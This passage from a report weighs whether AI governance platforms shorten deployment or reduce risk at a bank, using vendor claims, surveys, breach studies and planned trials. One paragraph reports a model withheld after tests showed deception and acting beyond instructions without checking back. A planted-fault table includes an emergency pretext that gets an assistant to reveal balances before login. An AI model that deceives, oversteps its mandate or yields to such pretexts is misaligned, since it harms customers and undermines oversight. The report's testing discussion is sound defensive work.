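- **Limits on the use of test data.** No new owner should be able to train models on the bank's conversations or study the failures of a rival's model without permission.
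- **Copies of any software that runs on the bank's servers,** with a licence to keep using it after support ends.
- **Notice before the vendor changes the model behind a grader or filter,** so that staff can check it against their labelled examples first.
- **Deletion on request,** with written confirmation, after the bank has checked its export.

A small bank may not get all of these from a large vendor. If it can get only one, the right to export its records matters most, because with those records it can recover from almost any of the other problems.

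An export clause gives the bank little assurance until someone has tried an export. During the trial, an engineer should export everything about the website assistant and try to answer an auditor's usual questions about versions, tests and approvals using only the exported files. The bank should repeat this test every year and keep the files on its own servers.

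## Whether the platforms shorten deployment

Vendors often promise that a platform will bring AI systems into use sooner, and many companies take a long time to deploy them. McKinsey's *Scaling analytics across financial services* reports that deployment at financial institutions takes up to 18 months. Domino Data Lab's *Reengineering model validation to unlock AI ROI* mentions a bank with an eleven-month gap between building a model and using it. How much time a platform can save depends on which steps take the longest.

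### The stages of lead time

Suppose the bank's website assistant would take 20 weeks without a platform, divided as follows. The weeks are invented.

| Stage | Weeks | What software can speed up | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 1 | Filling in the form, assigning a risk tier | Deciding whether to fund the idea |
| Data access | 3 | Finding data that an earlier project has cleared | Negotiating with the data's owner |
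| Building | 5 | Little, unless the product includes development tools | Most of the engineering |
| Testing | 2 | Generating and running the cases | Labelling replies, fixing faults |
| Review | 6 | Notifying reviewers, filling in documents | Reading and judging |
| Approval | 2 | Putting the evidence in one file | Waiting for a committee to meet |
| Release | 1 | Checking that every approval exists | Training call-centre staff |

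If the stages run one after another, the effect of speeding up one of them is:

fall in lead time = the stage's share of lead time × the fall in that stage

Review takes 6 of the 20 weeks of lead time, so speeding it up can cut lead time by at most 30%. If a platform halves review time, lead time falls by 15%, to 17 weeks. If engineers then need an extra week to enter data into the platform, lead time is 18 weeks, a fall of only 10%.

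Overlapping the stages can also shorten deployment. Lumenova AI's *Governance as an Accelerator* (2026) describes a team that spends six months on a model and then has to rebuild it, because the risk staff ask about bias and explanations only once it is finished. Domino Data Lab recommends checking a model while engineers are still building it. If the bank's reviewers did four of their six weeks' work during building and testing, the assistant would be ready in 16 weeks. That would be a 20% reduction, compared with 15% from the platform, and the bank wouldn't need the platform to achieve it.

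Software can shorten deployment more when reviewers are overloaded. A six-week review may contain only 20 hours of reading, with the file in a queue the rest of the time. Credo AI's *Enterprise AI Governance Platform* advertises a 60% cut in manual governance work, which would directly save only 12 hours of the six weeks. But a small cut in work can greatly shorten a queue. Suppose a team can handle ten cases a week and receives nine, at random times. In the simplest standard queueing model, a case then takes a week on average, nearly all of it waiting. If software cuts the work per case by 10%, the average falls to about half a week.

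A platform doesn't shorten the wait for a committee that meets once a month. To shorten it, a bank would have to hold more meetings or let low-risk systems go ahead without committee review.

### Claims about a single stage

EPAM, a software and consulting firm, built an AI registry for an unnamed chemical manufacturer that had relied on spreadsheets and email. EPAM's *Using AI Governance to Save Time for a Global Chemical Company* reports that the time needed for risk assessment fell from weeks to minutes, an improvement of 99.9%.

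A cut from weeks to minutes is arithmetically possible, since three working weeks contain 7,200 minutes and 0.1% of that is about seven minutes. However, EPAM does not give the original time in hours or the number of assessments behind the figure. The "weeks" probably include time spent waiting for replies, while the "minutes" may cover only the time somebody spends using the registry. If a compliance officer still checks the result several days later, the new process takes days. Risk assessment is also only one stage of deployment. If it took three of the bank's 20 weeks, eliminating it would cut lead time by 15%.

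Several other accounts cover data access, review or the running of the governance process.

- IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance* is about how quickly IBM clears data for its own AI projects.
- Celent's *General Bank of Canada* (2025) is a profile of an award-winning project that used ValidMind, a platform for checking models.
- Evalueserve's *Make your model validation 50% more efficient* promotes a module for automated model testing.
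- Credo AI describes Mastercard's reviews of generative AI.
- IBM's *AI at scale* covers governance at Infosys, an IT services company.

| Source | Measure | Compared with | Sample | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPAM | Risk assessment time, down 99.9% | Spreadsheets and email, no hours given | One unnamed company | EPAM built the registry |
| IBM | Data clearance time, down 58% for outside data and 62% for IBM's own | Earlier clearance, no length given | IBM, over eight months | IBM sells the software |
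| Celent | Validation time, down 70% | "Baseline estimates" | One bank | The award publicises ValidMind |
| Evalueserve | Validation cycle, down 60% | Manual testing | One unnamed US investment bank | Evalueserve built the module |
| Credo AI | Review time and effort, "substantially reduced" | Manual review | Mastercard | Credo AI sells the platform |
| IBM | "Operational efficiency", up 150% | Not stated | Infosys | IBM and Infosys sell the system together |

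General Bank of Canada's 70% saving is relative to a forecast, so a forecast that was too high would exaggerate it. The bank may have had no established process to time, since regulation required it to set up a way of checking its models.

IBM's figures are its own estimates, but they concern a stage that most vendors ignore. If data access took three of the bank's 20 weeks, a 60% cut would save 1.8 weeks, or 9% of lead time. IBM says new standards for recording where data came from helped produce the gains. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer rules, which a company can write without buying a platform.

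It is unclear what the Infosys figure measures. If "efficiency" is the number of cases that staff handle per hour, a rise of 150% means 60% less staff time per case. A more useful detail is that low-risk tools and those on an approved list go through without manual handling. This could remove weeks of review for a translation tool, but it would not shorten the review of an assistant that can block cards.

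Credo AI gives no figure for Mastercard but explains how its platform could save time. The platform automatically notifies reviewers in seven functions, including security, legal and brand, when somebody submits a new use. If each reviewer needed three working days and they worked in turn, the review would take 21 working days. If all seven started at once, it could take three, although in practice it would take as long as the slowest reviewer needed.

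### Claims about the whole process

ModelOp (2025) reports that a major financial services firm halved its time to market with ModelOp's software. ModelOp also lists a 50% reduction for RBC Capital Markets, part of Royal Bank of Canada, and for an unnamed Fortune 500 company that used AI to detect fraud. ModelOp doesn't give the original lead time, the period or the number of models in any of these accounts.

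To halve the bank's 20 weeks, a platform would have to eliminate the proposal, review, approval and release stages. Larger gains are possible at a company that starts with no working release process than at a bank that already releases software every week. In the fraud case, finished models sat unused because the company found it too complicated and risky to put them into production.

Domino Data Lab promises to shorten a model's life cycle from six months to six weeks, and refers to results from Moody's, the credit-rating company. Lumenova AI writes that standard tests cut validation from weeks to days, but offers only reasoning, not measurements, to support this. Hull writes in *AI Governance Case Studies* that companies with mature governance reach the market 31% faster, but gives no source for the figure. Hull runs a company that sells tools for tracking AI-written code.

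Commissioned studies give more detail about their methods. Microsoft paid Forrester to study Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications that also includes monitoring and controls. Forrester interviewed ten people at five organisations and surveyed 154 users. It combined their answers into one imaginary company with revenue of $10 billion, and calculated that the company would get a return of 327% over three years.

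One interviewee reported a 30% to 40% improvement in time to market for agents. Everyone in the study had used Foundry and was comparing it with how they remembered working before, so the study can't show how much faster companies without Foundry became over the same period. Forrester also assumes in its model that technical staff save 35% of their time from the second year. But only about a quarter of survey respondents reported a labour saving above 30% (48% of the 52% who reported any saving).

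Faster time to market accounts for $12.3 million of the $49.5 million in benefits. Forrester attributes it to easier server management and more productive engineers, and lists confidence in security and governance among the benefits it did not quantify. The study therefore supports the claim that the platform speeds up building, but provides very little evidence on whether a registry or an approval workflow gets a system released sooner. It also counts two months of piloting and set-up and five full-time staff to maintain the platform, which are costs that vendors tend to leave out.

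OneTrust (2024) called a similar Forrester study "independent" in the headline summary of a press release that also disclosed that OneTrust had commissioned the study. The study's 75% improvement was in privacy teams' productivity, not AI lead time.

### Surveys that vendors sponsor

For the 2025 survey behind ModelOp's release, ModelOp and the research firm Corinium questioned 100 senior AI and data leaders in North America. ModelOp reported that 56% of generative AI projects take 6 to 18 months to get from intake to production. Corinium later attributed that timeline to more than half of enterprises, which is a different claim because a share of enterprises counts a company with 80 projects the same as a company with three. Even if the 100 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way.

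In ModelOp's *How Does Your AI Governance Strategy Stack Up?* (2025), 44% of respondents complained that the governance process took too long. Corinium's *New Data Shows Why AI Governance Must Start Before You Build Anything* adds that 36% managed proposals with spreadsheets, email or other manual methods, and only 23% had a standard process for intake and management. Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, based on a survey of 200 technical leaders and practitioners, calls governance the biggest barrier to AI across an organisation. These answers show demand for a faster process, but not that buying software provides one.

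DataRobot's *Driving value into the model validation process using automated machine learning* cites an older McKinsey survey that comes closer to showing why deployment is slow. Among leading financial institutions, 76% of respondents named incomplete or poor documentation as the largest barrier to their validation timelines. A platform could plausibly help, because software can fill in settings and test results. DataRobot sells such software and promises to cut documentation from weeks to seconds, but that promise excludes the sections people have to write.

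Corinium's *The AI Portfolio Explosion* (2026) found that most generative AI uses now reached production within six months, with the largest group taking one to three months. Corinium also reports that adoption of governance platforms had "surged", and ModelOp's *Can You Scale AI Without Losing Control (or ROI)?* (2026) puts the share of companies using commercial platforms at 49%.

The platforms may not have caused the improvement. Corinium gives part of the credit to ready-made AI from outside suppliers, and AI coding tools also improved during that year. Half the respondents used a commercial platform, and comparing their lead times with those of the other half would be much more informative than the general trend, but ModelOp's published findings do not include that comparison.

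The speed of deployment is uncertain. ModelOp reports that 60% of agentic uses reach production within three months, while Corinium writes that most do so "within three to six months". Both seem to describe the same survey, so at least one statement is badly worded.

Faster deployment may not bring better results either. Computer Weekly's *Domino Data Lab* (2026) reports on Domino's survey of 639 senior AI leaders, 93% of whom said their ability to put AI into production had improved. But the share whose returns did not outpace their investment stayed at 57%.

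None of the evidence above comes from an independent controlled study. The figures for platforms come mostly from vendors, customers whom vendors chose to feature, or vendor-sponsored research, and none compares buyers with similar companies that did not buy. Platforms probably speed up some reviews, but the evidence is too weak for a reliable estimate of their effect on lead time.

### When a check should delay release

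New checks add time to deployment, and sometimes they should. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

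These were OpenAI's own tests, but a commercial platform that found the same fault should have the same effect. Judged by lead time alone, such a test looks like a failure. Suppose the bank's new tests reveal that the assistant sometimes blocks the wrong card, and the repair takes three weeks. The platform had reduced lead time from 20 weeks to 18, and the repair raises it to 21. Without the tests, the bank would have released the assistant three weeks earlier and learned about the fault from customers whose cards had been wrongly blocked.

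Precautions also take time before anyone finds a fault in the product. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements.

Some delays aren't worthwhile, though. In the earlier release-threshold example, a test with 300 cases blocked a good assistant 78% of the time. If each failure leads to two weeks of investigation and retesting, this test adds an average of about 1.6 weeks to a good system's lead time, even if the retest always passes. That would cancel most of the two weeks the platform saved. The version with 2,000 cases blocks the same assistant 21% of the time and adds about 0.4 weeks, plus the time needed to label the extra cases.

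### Measuring the effect fairly

Before it buys a platform, the bank has to spend several months recording when each project enters and leaves each stage, and how much of that time people spend working on it. It should measure lead time from the first budget request or written proposal. If it measures from the registry entry instead, staff who work on an idea for a month before registering it will appear to have become a month faster.

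The next step is to give the platform to business units on different dates. Half might get it in January and the other half in December, with the order drawn by lot because the keenest units tend to be faster anyway. Staff would then compare how long the two groups took to deploy projects proposed between January and April, most of which should be finished before the second group gets the platform.

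| | Lead time before January | Projects proposed January to April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with the platform | 20 weeks | 16 weeks | −4 weeks |
| Units still waiting | 20 weeks | 18 weeks | −2 weeks |

The best estimate of the platform's effect is two weeks, which is the four-week improvement in the first row minus the two-week improvement in the waiting units. The waiting units perhaps became faster because their engineers had better coding tools. A vendor's case study would report the full four weeks as a 20% improvement.

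A two-week difference in lead times is hard to detect. If lead times have a standard deviation of eight weeks, the bank would need about 250 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Review times are better to measure. To detect a fall from six weeks to three, with a standard deviation of three weeks, the bank would need only about 16 projects in each group. Both numbers would be somewhat higher in practice, because projects in the same unit share reviewers and habits.

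Staff should compare projects within the same risk tier. Suppose the bank has equal numbers of high-tier projects, which take 30 weeks, and low-tier projects, which take 10. The average is 20 weeks. If low-tier projects grow to three-quarters of the total, the average falls to 15 weeks without any project getting faster. A registry could easily cause such a shift by recording small tools that were previously overlooked. The mix of tiers may also have affected the surveys, since ModelOp found that higher-risk agents typically took 6 to 12 months.

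The count should also include abandoned projects. GPT-6.1 Astra has no release date, so an average of the time taken to release models would leave it out. If a platform led the bank to drop its slowest projects, that average would fall even though no model had been released sooner. Measuring the share of all proposals in use after 26 weeks avoids this problem, as long as staff also record why the others stopped.

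Finally, the bank should count the faults that appear after release. The units with the platform may find more of them because they have better monitoring, so the same reviewers could label a random sample of 500 replies from each released assistant without knowing which group the assistant came from. If lead time falls by two weeks and the fault rate stays the same, the platform has saved time, but if the fault rate doubles, customers are finding faults that testing should have caught.

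A bank with only a dozen projects a year can't run this experiment. It can still time each stage of its own projects, which may show that five of the assistant's six weeks in review went to waiting for one lawyer. It can also ask the vendor for a reference customer's stage dates on the last 20 projects before the purchase and the first 20 after it, including abandoned projects.

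## Whether the platforms reduce risk

A platform reduces risk if people suffer less harm with it than they would without it. Vendors and surveys usually measure something else, such as the number of reviews completed, and report the result as lower risk. Each of four outcomes needs its own evidence, because any of them can improve without the others.

| Outcome | Example at the bank | What can still go wrong |
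|---|---|---|
| More checks done | Every high-tier system goes through red teaming | The tests may be too easy to reveal anything |
| More faults found | A test shows that the assistant sometimes blocks the wrong card | Managers may release it anyway, or the repair may fail |
| Fewer incidents | Fewer customers have a card wrongly blocked | The remaining incidents may be the worst ones |
| Less harm per incident | Staff unblock the card within an hour instead of a day | Many small incidents can still add up |

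Recorded incidents can rise while real ones fall, because better monitoring helps staff notice more of them. Suppose 10% of the bank's AI systems have a serious incident each year, and staff notice 40% of those incidents. The log then shows incidents in 4% of systems. If a platform halves the real rate to 5% but raises the share that staff notice to 90%, the log shows 4.5%. A manager who looked only at the log would conclude that the platform had slightly increased risk.

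### Gartner's survey of 360 organisations

In the second quarter of 2025 Gartner surveyed 360 organisations and found that those with an AI governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve highly effective AI governance than those without one. Gartner (2025) also reported, apparently from the same survey, that organisations that invested in third-party governance products were 1.9 times more likely to report higher business value from generative AI. The respondents came from organisations with at least 250 employees in North America, Europe and Asia/Pacific, in every industry except IT software.

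Neither result measures incidents or harm. "Effective governance" probably reflects mainly the checks that were done, and business value is not a measure of risk. Gartner analyst Kjell Carlsson pointed out that some governance practices only reduce risk and support compliance, while others also raise value, so a product could prevent serious failures without raising the 1.9 figure.

The subtitle of the release about business value refers to "odds", so the 1.9 is probably an odds ratio, and the increase in probability would be less than 1.9 times. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 20% of organisations without the products report high value, their odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 1.9 gives odds of 0.475 for organisations with the products, which is a probability of 0.475 ÷ 1.475, or about 32%. This is 1.6 times the original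 20%.

The difference between the two kinds of ratio grows as the outcome becomes more common.

| Share without the product | Share with it, odds ratio 1.9 | Share with it, odds ratio 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% (1.8 times) | 15% (3.0 times) |
| 20% | 32% (1.6 times) | 46% (2.3 times) |
| 50% | 66% (1.3 times) | 77% (1.5 times) |

Gartner's releases don't give the shares for organisations without the products, so a reader can't tell which row is closest. Gartner doesn't mention odds in the release with the 3.4 figure. If 3.4 is a plain ratio of probabilities, at most 29% of the organisations without a platform can have had highly effective governance, since 3.4 times any higher share would exceed 100%.

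### Why platform owners might report better results anyway

Gartner does not explain how it measured effectiveness, but the survey respondents very probably rated their own organisations. Someone who persuaded the board to spend $100,000 a year on a platform has a reason to rate the result highly. Respondents may also consider governance effective because the company has a registry and an approval workflow, in which case installing a platform immediately improves the rating.

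Confounding is a bigger problem because, as in the comparison of bought and built AI projects, the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose committed companies, with a budget and experienced staff, have a 60% chance of highly effective governance and other companies have a 10% chance, whether or not they own a platform. If 72% of platform owners are committed companies but only 20% of non-owners are, then 46% of owners and 20% of non-owners will have highly effective governance. The odds ratio would be 3.4 even though the platforms had no effect.

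Nobody knows whether the real groups differ that much. Gartner could reduce the uncertainty by comparing owners and non-owners with similar budgets, staff and experience, but its releases don't describe such a comparison.

In the same results, organisations that could extend generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users were 3.3 times more likely to report higher value. Gartner presents this as a reason to expand safely, but companies also tend to expand tools that have already proved valuable, so the value may have come before the expansion.

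One comparison in the survey is still useful to a buyer. Gartner reports that organisations that regularly assessed their AI systems were more than three times as likely to achieve high value, compared with two times for those that gave users role-specific guidance and 1.9 times for those that bought products. These figures have the same weaknesses, but they don't support the idea that buying a product matters more than assessing systems or guiding users. The bank can run regular assessments with free tools.

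Gartner also projects that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20%, but a company could save that money without preventing any incidents.

### What the 2025 breach study measured

A figure in dollars comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Breaches at organisations that used AI governance technology cost $191,893 less than average. The average was $4.44 million, so the difference is about 4%. (The chart with the $191,893 figure gives the average as $4.88 million, which was the previous year's, but the difference is about 4% either way.)

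Every organisation in the study had suffered a data breach, so the study can't show whether the technology prevents breaches, only whether breaches cost less at organisations that have it. Wrongly blocked cards and wrong advice about overdraft fees would not count as data breaches.

The average cost of a breach can also rise when platforms reduce total losses. Suppose a group of companies would have ten breaches without a platform, five costing $1 million each and five costing $7 million each. The total is $40 million and the average is $4 million. If platforms prevent four of the smaller breaches, the total falls to $36 million but the average rises to $6 million. A study of only breached companies would find a higher average cost among platform owners, even though the platforms had saved $4 million.

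The rest of IBM's chart casts doubt on whether the technology caused the $191,893 saving. Of the chart's 30 factors, 21 lower the cost of a breach, and AI governance technology ranks tenth among them, just behind employee training. The 21 savings add up to about $3.77 million, which would leave a company with all 21 factors a breach cost of less than $700,000, a figure that is hard to believe. IBM examined each factor in isolation, so a well-run company that has 15 of the 21 contributes its low costs to all 15 figures.

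The chart also shows a saving of $196,951 for "quantum security tools", slightly more than for AI governance technology. No attacker at the time had a quantum computer that could break commercial encryption, so these tools can hardly have saved that much by stopping quantum attacks. A more likely explanation is that companies that buy such tools early also have good security in general, which could also explain the figure for AI governance.

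Most of the breaches had no reported connection with the organisation's AI. In the study, 13% of organisations reported a security incident involving their AI models or applications, and 20% reported one involving shadow AI, so at most a third reported either, leaving aside respondents who were unsure. If AI governance technology helped only in those breaches, it would have to save about $580,000 in each to lower the overall average by $191,893. But breaches involving attacks on an organisation's AI cost only about $20,000 more than the average breach, and those involving shadow AI about $190,000 more. A saving of $580,000 per breach is possible but would be surprisingly large.

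IBM acknowledges other limits. The sample wasn't random, so margins of error don't apply, and it probably favours organisations with mature security programmes. Ponemon did not test whether organisations that declined to take part had different costs. It also extrapolated costs from interviewees' estimates, which it collected on number lines to protect confidentiality. This method is far too imprecise to support a figure as exact as $191,893.

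IBM, which sells watsonx.governance, sponsored, analysed and published the study. Its recommendations include investing in integrated security and governance software. CIO Influence, a trade website that distributes the report, promotes watsonx.governance on the same page. IBM's commercial interest may affect which findings are emphasised, even if the data are accurate.

Two other figures in IBM's report are easy to misuse. The $670,000 for shadow AI is the difference in breach cost between organisations that had a lot of it and those that had little or none. Compared with the average breach, the extra cost is about $200,000. IBM also attributes a saving of $1.9 million to extensive use of "security AI and automation", but this means AI that helps security teams detect and contain attacks, so the figure isn't evidence that software for governing AI saves money.

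### The apparent fall in use in 2026

IBM (2026) based its next study on 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), reported use of AI governance technology fell from 39% to 33%. Whether these figures show that a third of companies use such technology, or that buyers are losing interest, depends on which organisations the percentages cover.

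The 39% covers only organisations that already had AI governance policies, which were 37% of the 2025 sample, so it represents about 87 of the 600 surveyed, or 14%. ComplexDiscovery does not state which organisations the 33% covers. If it also covers only those with policies, which were 32% of the 2026 sample, it represents about 64 of the 602 surveyed, or 11%. If it covers all 602, it represents about 199, and use may have risen sharply instead of falling.

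Even on the first reading, the fall from 39% to 33% is weak evidence of a trend. In random samples of that size, a change at least that large in either direction would happen by chance about one time in five. These samples weren't random, and Ponemon recruits different organisations every year. The 2026 question also had three new answer options, which may have changed how people responded to the old ones. Reported use of four other controls, including approval processes and staff training, also fell by five to seven percentage points. Only adversarial testing rose, from 22% to 25%.

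A 2026 figure for AI governance technology would show whether the $191,893 saving was stable, but neither the ComplexDiscovery article nor its revised version, Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), gives one. *Policy without control* notes that IBM published only 20 of the 30 cost factors it had analysed. Vendors who still quote $191,893 are therefore using a 2025 result that the published coverage of the 2026 study neither confirms nor contradicts.

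About 303 of the 602 breached organisations surveyed, or half, said they plan to spend more on security tools and governance. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports the figure as 85% of breached organisations. ComplexDiscovery traced that percentage to a follow-up survey in May, which 456 of the 602 answered. The 85% applies only to the roughly 356 organisations that knew about new threats from frontier AI models. The rest of the original sample either gave a different answer or were not part of that group.

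Companies also buy governance tools because something has gone wrong. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that more than half of organisations plan to invest in AI security and governance tools after a breach. If they follow through, a later survey could find more past incidents among companies that have the tools than among those that don't, which would make useful products look harmful. Confounding can bias a comparison in either direction.

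The 2026 study has a suggestive result about one safeguard, access controls. According to ComplexDiscovery, 21% of the organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application, and 92% of the affected organisations lacked proper access controls on their AI. Across the whole sample, 40% applied access controls to AI models and data. These figures imply that about 32% of organisations without the controls had an AI incident, compared with about 4% of those with them.

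That is a much larger difference than any in Gartner's survey, and it concerns incidents, but hindsight probably exaggerates it. Companies are more likely to examine their controls, and decide they were not "proper", after an attack. The two questions may also have used different definitions. Still, limiting who and what can access a model is a plausible way to prevent attacks on it. The bank can do this in its existing login system, with or without a governance platform.

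### What the research reviews found

Academic researchers have studied tools for responsible AI for years but have seldom measured whether the tools reduce harm.

| Review | Material | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Berman and colleagues | 37 publications about 27 tools | How developers and researchers evaluate tools |
| Ojewale and colleagues | 390 tools and 35 interviews | Which tools exist and what auditors lack |
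| Deng and colleagues | 161 studies of people who build AI in industry | How practices have changed and what gets in the way |

The most relevant of these, *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024), covered 27 tools, including software toolkits, workshop guides and documentation templates. Most of the evaluations tested how easily people could use the tool, often through interviews or by watching a few people work with it in a laboratory. Few examined whether the tool changed how a company developed AI, or what happened to the people affected. PASTA's user study, which had twelve participants and collected usability ratings, fits this pattern.

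Berman and colleagues distinguish efficacy, which is whether a tool can work under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, which is whether it makes a difference in ordinary use. Trials often confuse the two. A red-teaming tool may find a fault when an expert runs it, but achieve nothing in a company where no one has time to read the report. Most evaluations in the review looked at individual users, although several people usually decide whether to repair or release a system.

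The review is limited as evidence about commercial platforms. Its search dates from late 2022, and its 27 tools were chosen from a longer list for variety, not at random. It excluded two tools because they were available only under commercial licences. All three researchers worked in industry research, and most of the tools came from industry. Vendors may have better evidence in unpublished reports, but buyers can't rely on reports that nobody outside the vendor has seen.

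Deng and colleagues review more recent work, up to August 2025. Of their 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some using more than one method. Only two included controlled experiments. Interviews can show why staff ignore a tool, but not how many incidents it prevented. The review also excluded tests that involved no people, so it doesn't cover technical benchmarks of tools such as guardrails. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI governance and monitoring products.

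The review does contain evidence that companies now do more checks. Studies before 2023 often described fairness testing as something a few individuals did on their own initiative, sometimes after a public scandal. Later studies describe established procedures, and developers in some teams test for fairness habitually. But a few studies of regulated fields, including finance, found that organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely provided expert staff or systematic support. A bank with such a requirement could report a large rise in completed checks and still find few additional faults.

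### The case for buying without proof

Vendors can fairly reply that their platforms may reduce risk even though this hasn't been proven. The market for governance platforms is young, and hardly anyone has run a study that could detect an effect. There are also good reasons to expect one. A filter that blocks a leaked account number prevents that leak, and a registry that reveals an unknown agent lets the bank remove its access to customer data. Some individual components have also had an effect in tests, such as the fixed rules that stopped agents from making forbidden calls.

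The bank can decide whether to buy a platform without scientific proof that it works. Suppose the bank has 40 AI systems, and a platform costs $225,000 a year, including half an engineer's time. If 10% of the systems have a serious incident each year and the platform halves that rate, it prevents two incidents a year and pays for itself if the average incident costs more than $112,500. If it lowers the rate only to 9.5%, it prevents one incident every five years, and the average incident would have to cost more than about $1.1 million. The bank's managers can judge which case is closer to their situation, even if they can't measure the platform's effect exactly.

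But the vendor's reply holds only if the platform does no harm, and it could do harm by giving staff false confidence. Suppose the bank's staff find 70 of every 100 faults by hand, and the platform finds 60. If staff keep reviewing as carefully as before and find 70% of the remaining 40, the total is 88. If they trust the green dashboard and find only 10% of the remaining 40, the total is 64, fewer than the 70 they found without the platform.

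The lack of proof is therefore a reason for the bank to keep its existing checks while it learns what the platform can do. It is also a reason to reject claims of a specific saving, because a vendor can't say that the effect is too hard to measure and also advertise its size.

### Why one company can't settle the question

The obvious test is to give the platform to half of the bank's systems, chosen by lot, and count incidents after a year. The difficulty is that serious incidents are too rare. Suppose the platform really does halve the share of systems with an incident, from 10% to 5%. The number of systems needed in each group is approximately:

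n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the same 5% significance level and 80% chance of detection as in the lead-time example. For the bank:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 431

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 435 systems per group, or 870 in total. If the platform instead cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%, the study would need about 4,670 systems per group.

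With its 40 systems, the bank would have 20 in each group. It should expect two systems with incidents in the group without the platform and one in the group with it. Even though the platform halves the risk, in about 39% of such trials the platform group would, by chance, have at least as many systems with incidents as the other group. That result could lead a manager to cancel an effective platform. To collect 435 years of experience per group, the bank would have to continue the trial for about 22 years, and both the systems and the platform would have changed by then.

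Several companies could combine their results, but they would need more than 870 systems, because systems in one company share staff and habits. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as a serious incident and look equally hard for incidents in both groups.

Large vendors are better placed to do this than their customers. A vendor with hundreds of customers could give them a new safeguard in random order and compare incidents between those who have it and those still waiting. An insurer that covers AI failures could compare claims, which are harder to overlook than entries in an internal log. Berman and colleagues point to education and medicine, where researchers have developed standards for testing whether an intervention works in schools and hospitals that keep changing. They acknowledge that software poses a further difficulty, because trials usually assume that the treatment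 stays the same and developers update their tools constantly.

### Planting known faults

The bank can learn much more from a small trial if it deliberately puts faults into its systems. Waiting for incidents provides little information because most systems don't have one. Each planted fault tests the platform, and the bank knows the right answer.

Someone outside the project and the vendor should choose the faults and keep the list secret. The trial should use a copy of each system with invented customers, so a planted fault can't harm anyone. Staff can test monitoring by replaying past conversations through the copy, with personal details removed. The table gives an example for each function.

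| Function | Planted fault | The platform has found it when |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | A small agent inside the customer-management software, which nobody registers | An entry or alert appears without anyone reporting the agent |
| Testing | An instruction that lets the assistant discuss a balance before login if the customer claims an emergency | The test report includes the failure |
| Monitoring | Last year's price list, back in the document store | An alert reaches the assistant's owner |
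| Guardrail | A reply that contains another test customer's address | The filter stops the reply |
| Documentation | An outdated bias report attached to the current credit model | The control stays open or reopens |

The trial could run like this:

1. Staff collect real faults from the bank's incident records, near misses and customer complaints, and adapt them. Faults that engineers invent at a desk tend to be too obvious.
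2. They write down what will count as a detection, how long the trial will last and what result would justify a purchase.
3. They run the platform for a week without planted faults, to see how many alarms it raises normally.
4. They plant 40 faults at random times over four weeks, without telling the vendor or the people who receive the alerts.
5. Staff who don't know which product raised an alarm check whether it was right.
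6. They remove every planted fault and confirm its removal against the list.

The bank should test its existing tools and reviewers on the same 40 faults, because a platform is worth buying only for what it adds. For example, the platform might find 32 faults and the existing process 24.

| | Existing process finds it | Existing process misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform finds it | 22 | 10 |
| Platform misses it | 2 | 6 |

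The platform found ten faults that the existing process missed, and the existing process found two that the platform missed. If the two were equally good at finding faults, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The bank therefore gets a fairly clear answer from 40 faults, whereas it would have needed 870 systems to get one from incidents. It should also keep its existing process, because the two together found 34 of the faults, two more than the platform alone.

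The platform found 32 of the 40 planted faults in this trial, a recall of 80%, but its true recall could be between about 65% and 90%. Results for a single function are much less certain. If the platform finds six of eight planted monitoring faults, its true recall for such faults could be between about 41% and 93%. The bank should therefore plant most of its faults where it intends to rely on the platform. If it wants the platform mainly to find unregistered agents, hiding 30 agents is more useful than planting six faults of each kind.

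### Counting false alarms, speed and repairs

Suppose the platform raises 90 alarms during the four weeks. Of these, 32 match planted faults, 12 reveal real faults that nobody planted, and 46 are false. Precision is 44 out of 90, or 49%, and staff handle 11 to 12 false alarms a week. Counting the 12 real faults as false alarms would be a serious mistake, because finding such faults is the platform's purpose.

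We can estimate the total number of real faults by dividing those 12 by the platform's 80% recall, as with the model grader's count. This suggests a total of about 15, so about three would still be undetected. The estimate will be too low if the planted faults were easier to find than real ones, as they often are.

To measure speed, the bank should record the share of all 40 faults found within an hour, a day and a week. An average detection time for only the detected faults would favour a product that finds the easy ones quickly and never finds the rest.

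The speed of detection helps to estimate the harm per incident. Suppose customers ask the assistant 500 questions a week about overdraft fees, and the old price list makes every answer wrong. If the platform alerts staff after two days and they correct the list at once, about 140 customers will have received a wrong answer. If the bank learns of the mistake from complaints after two weeks, the number is 1,000. The bank can measure this difference in the trial, without waiting for a real incident.

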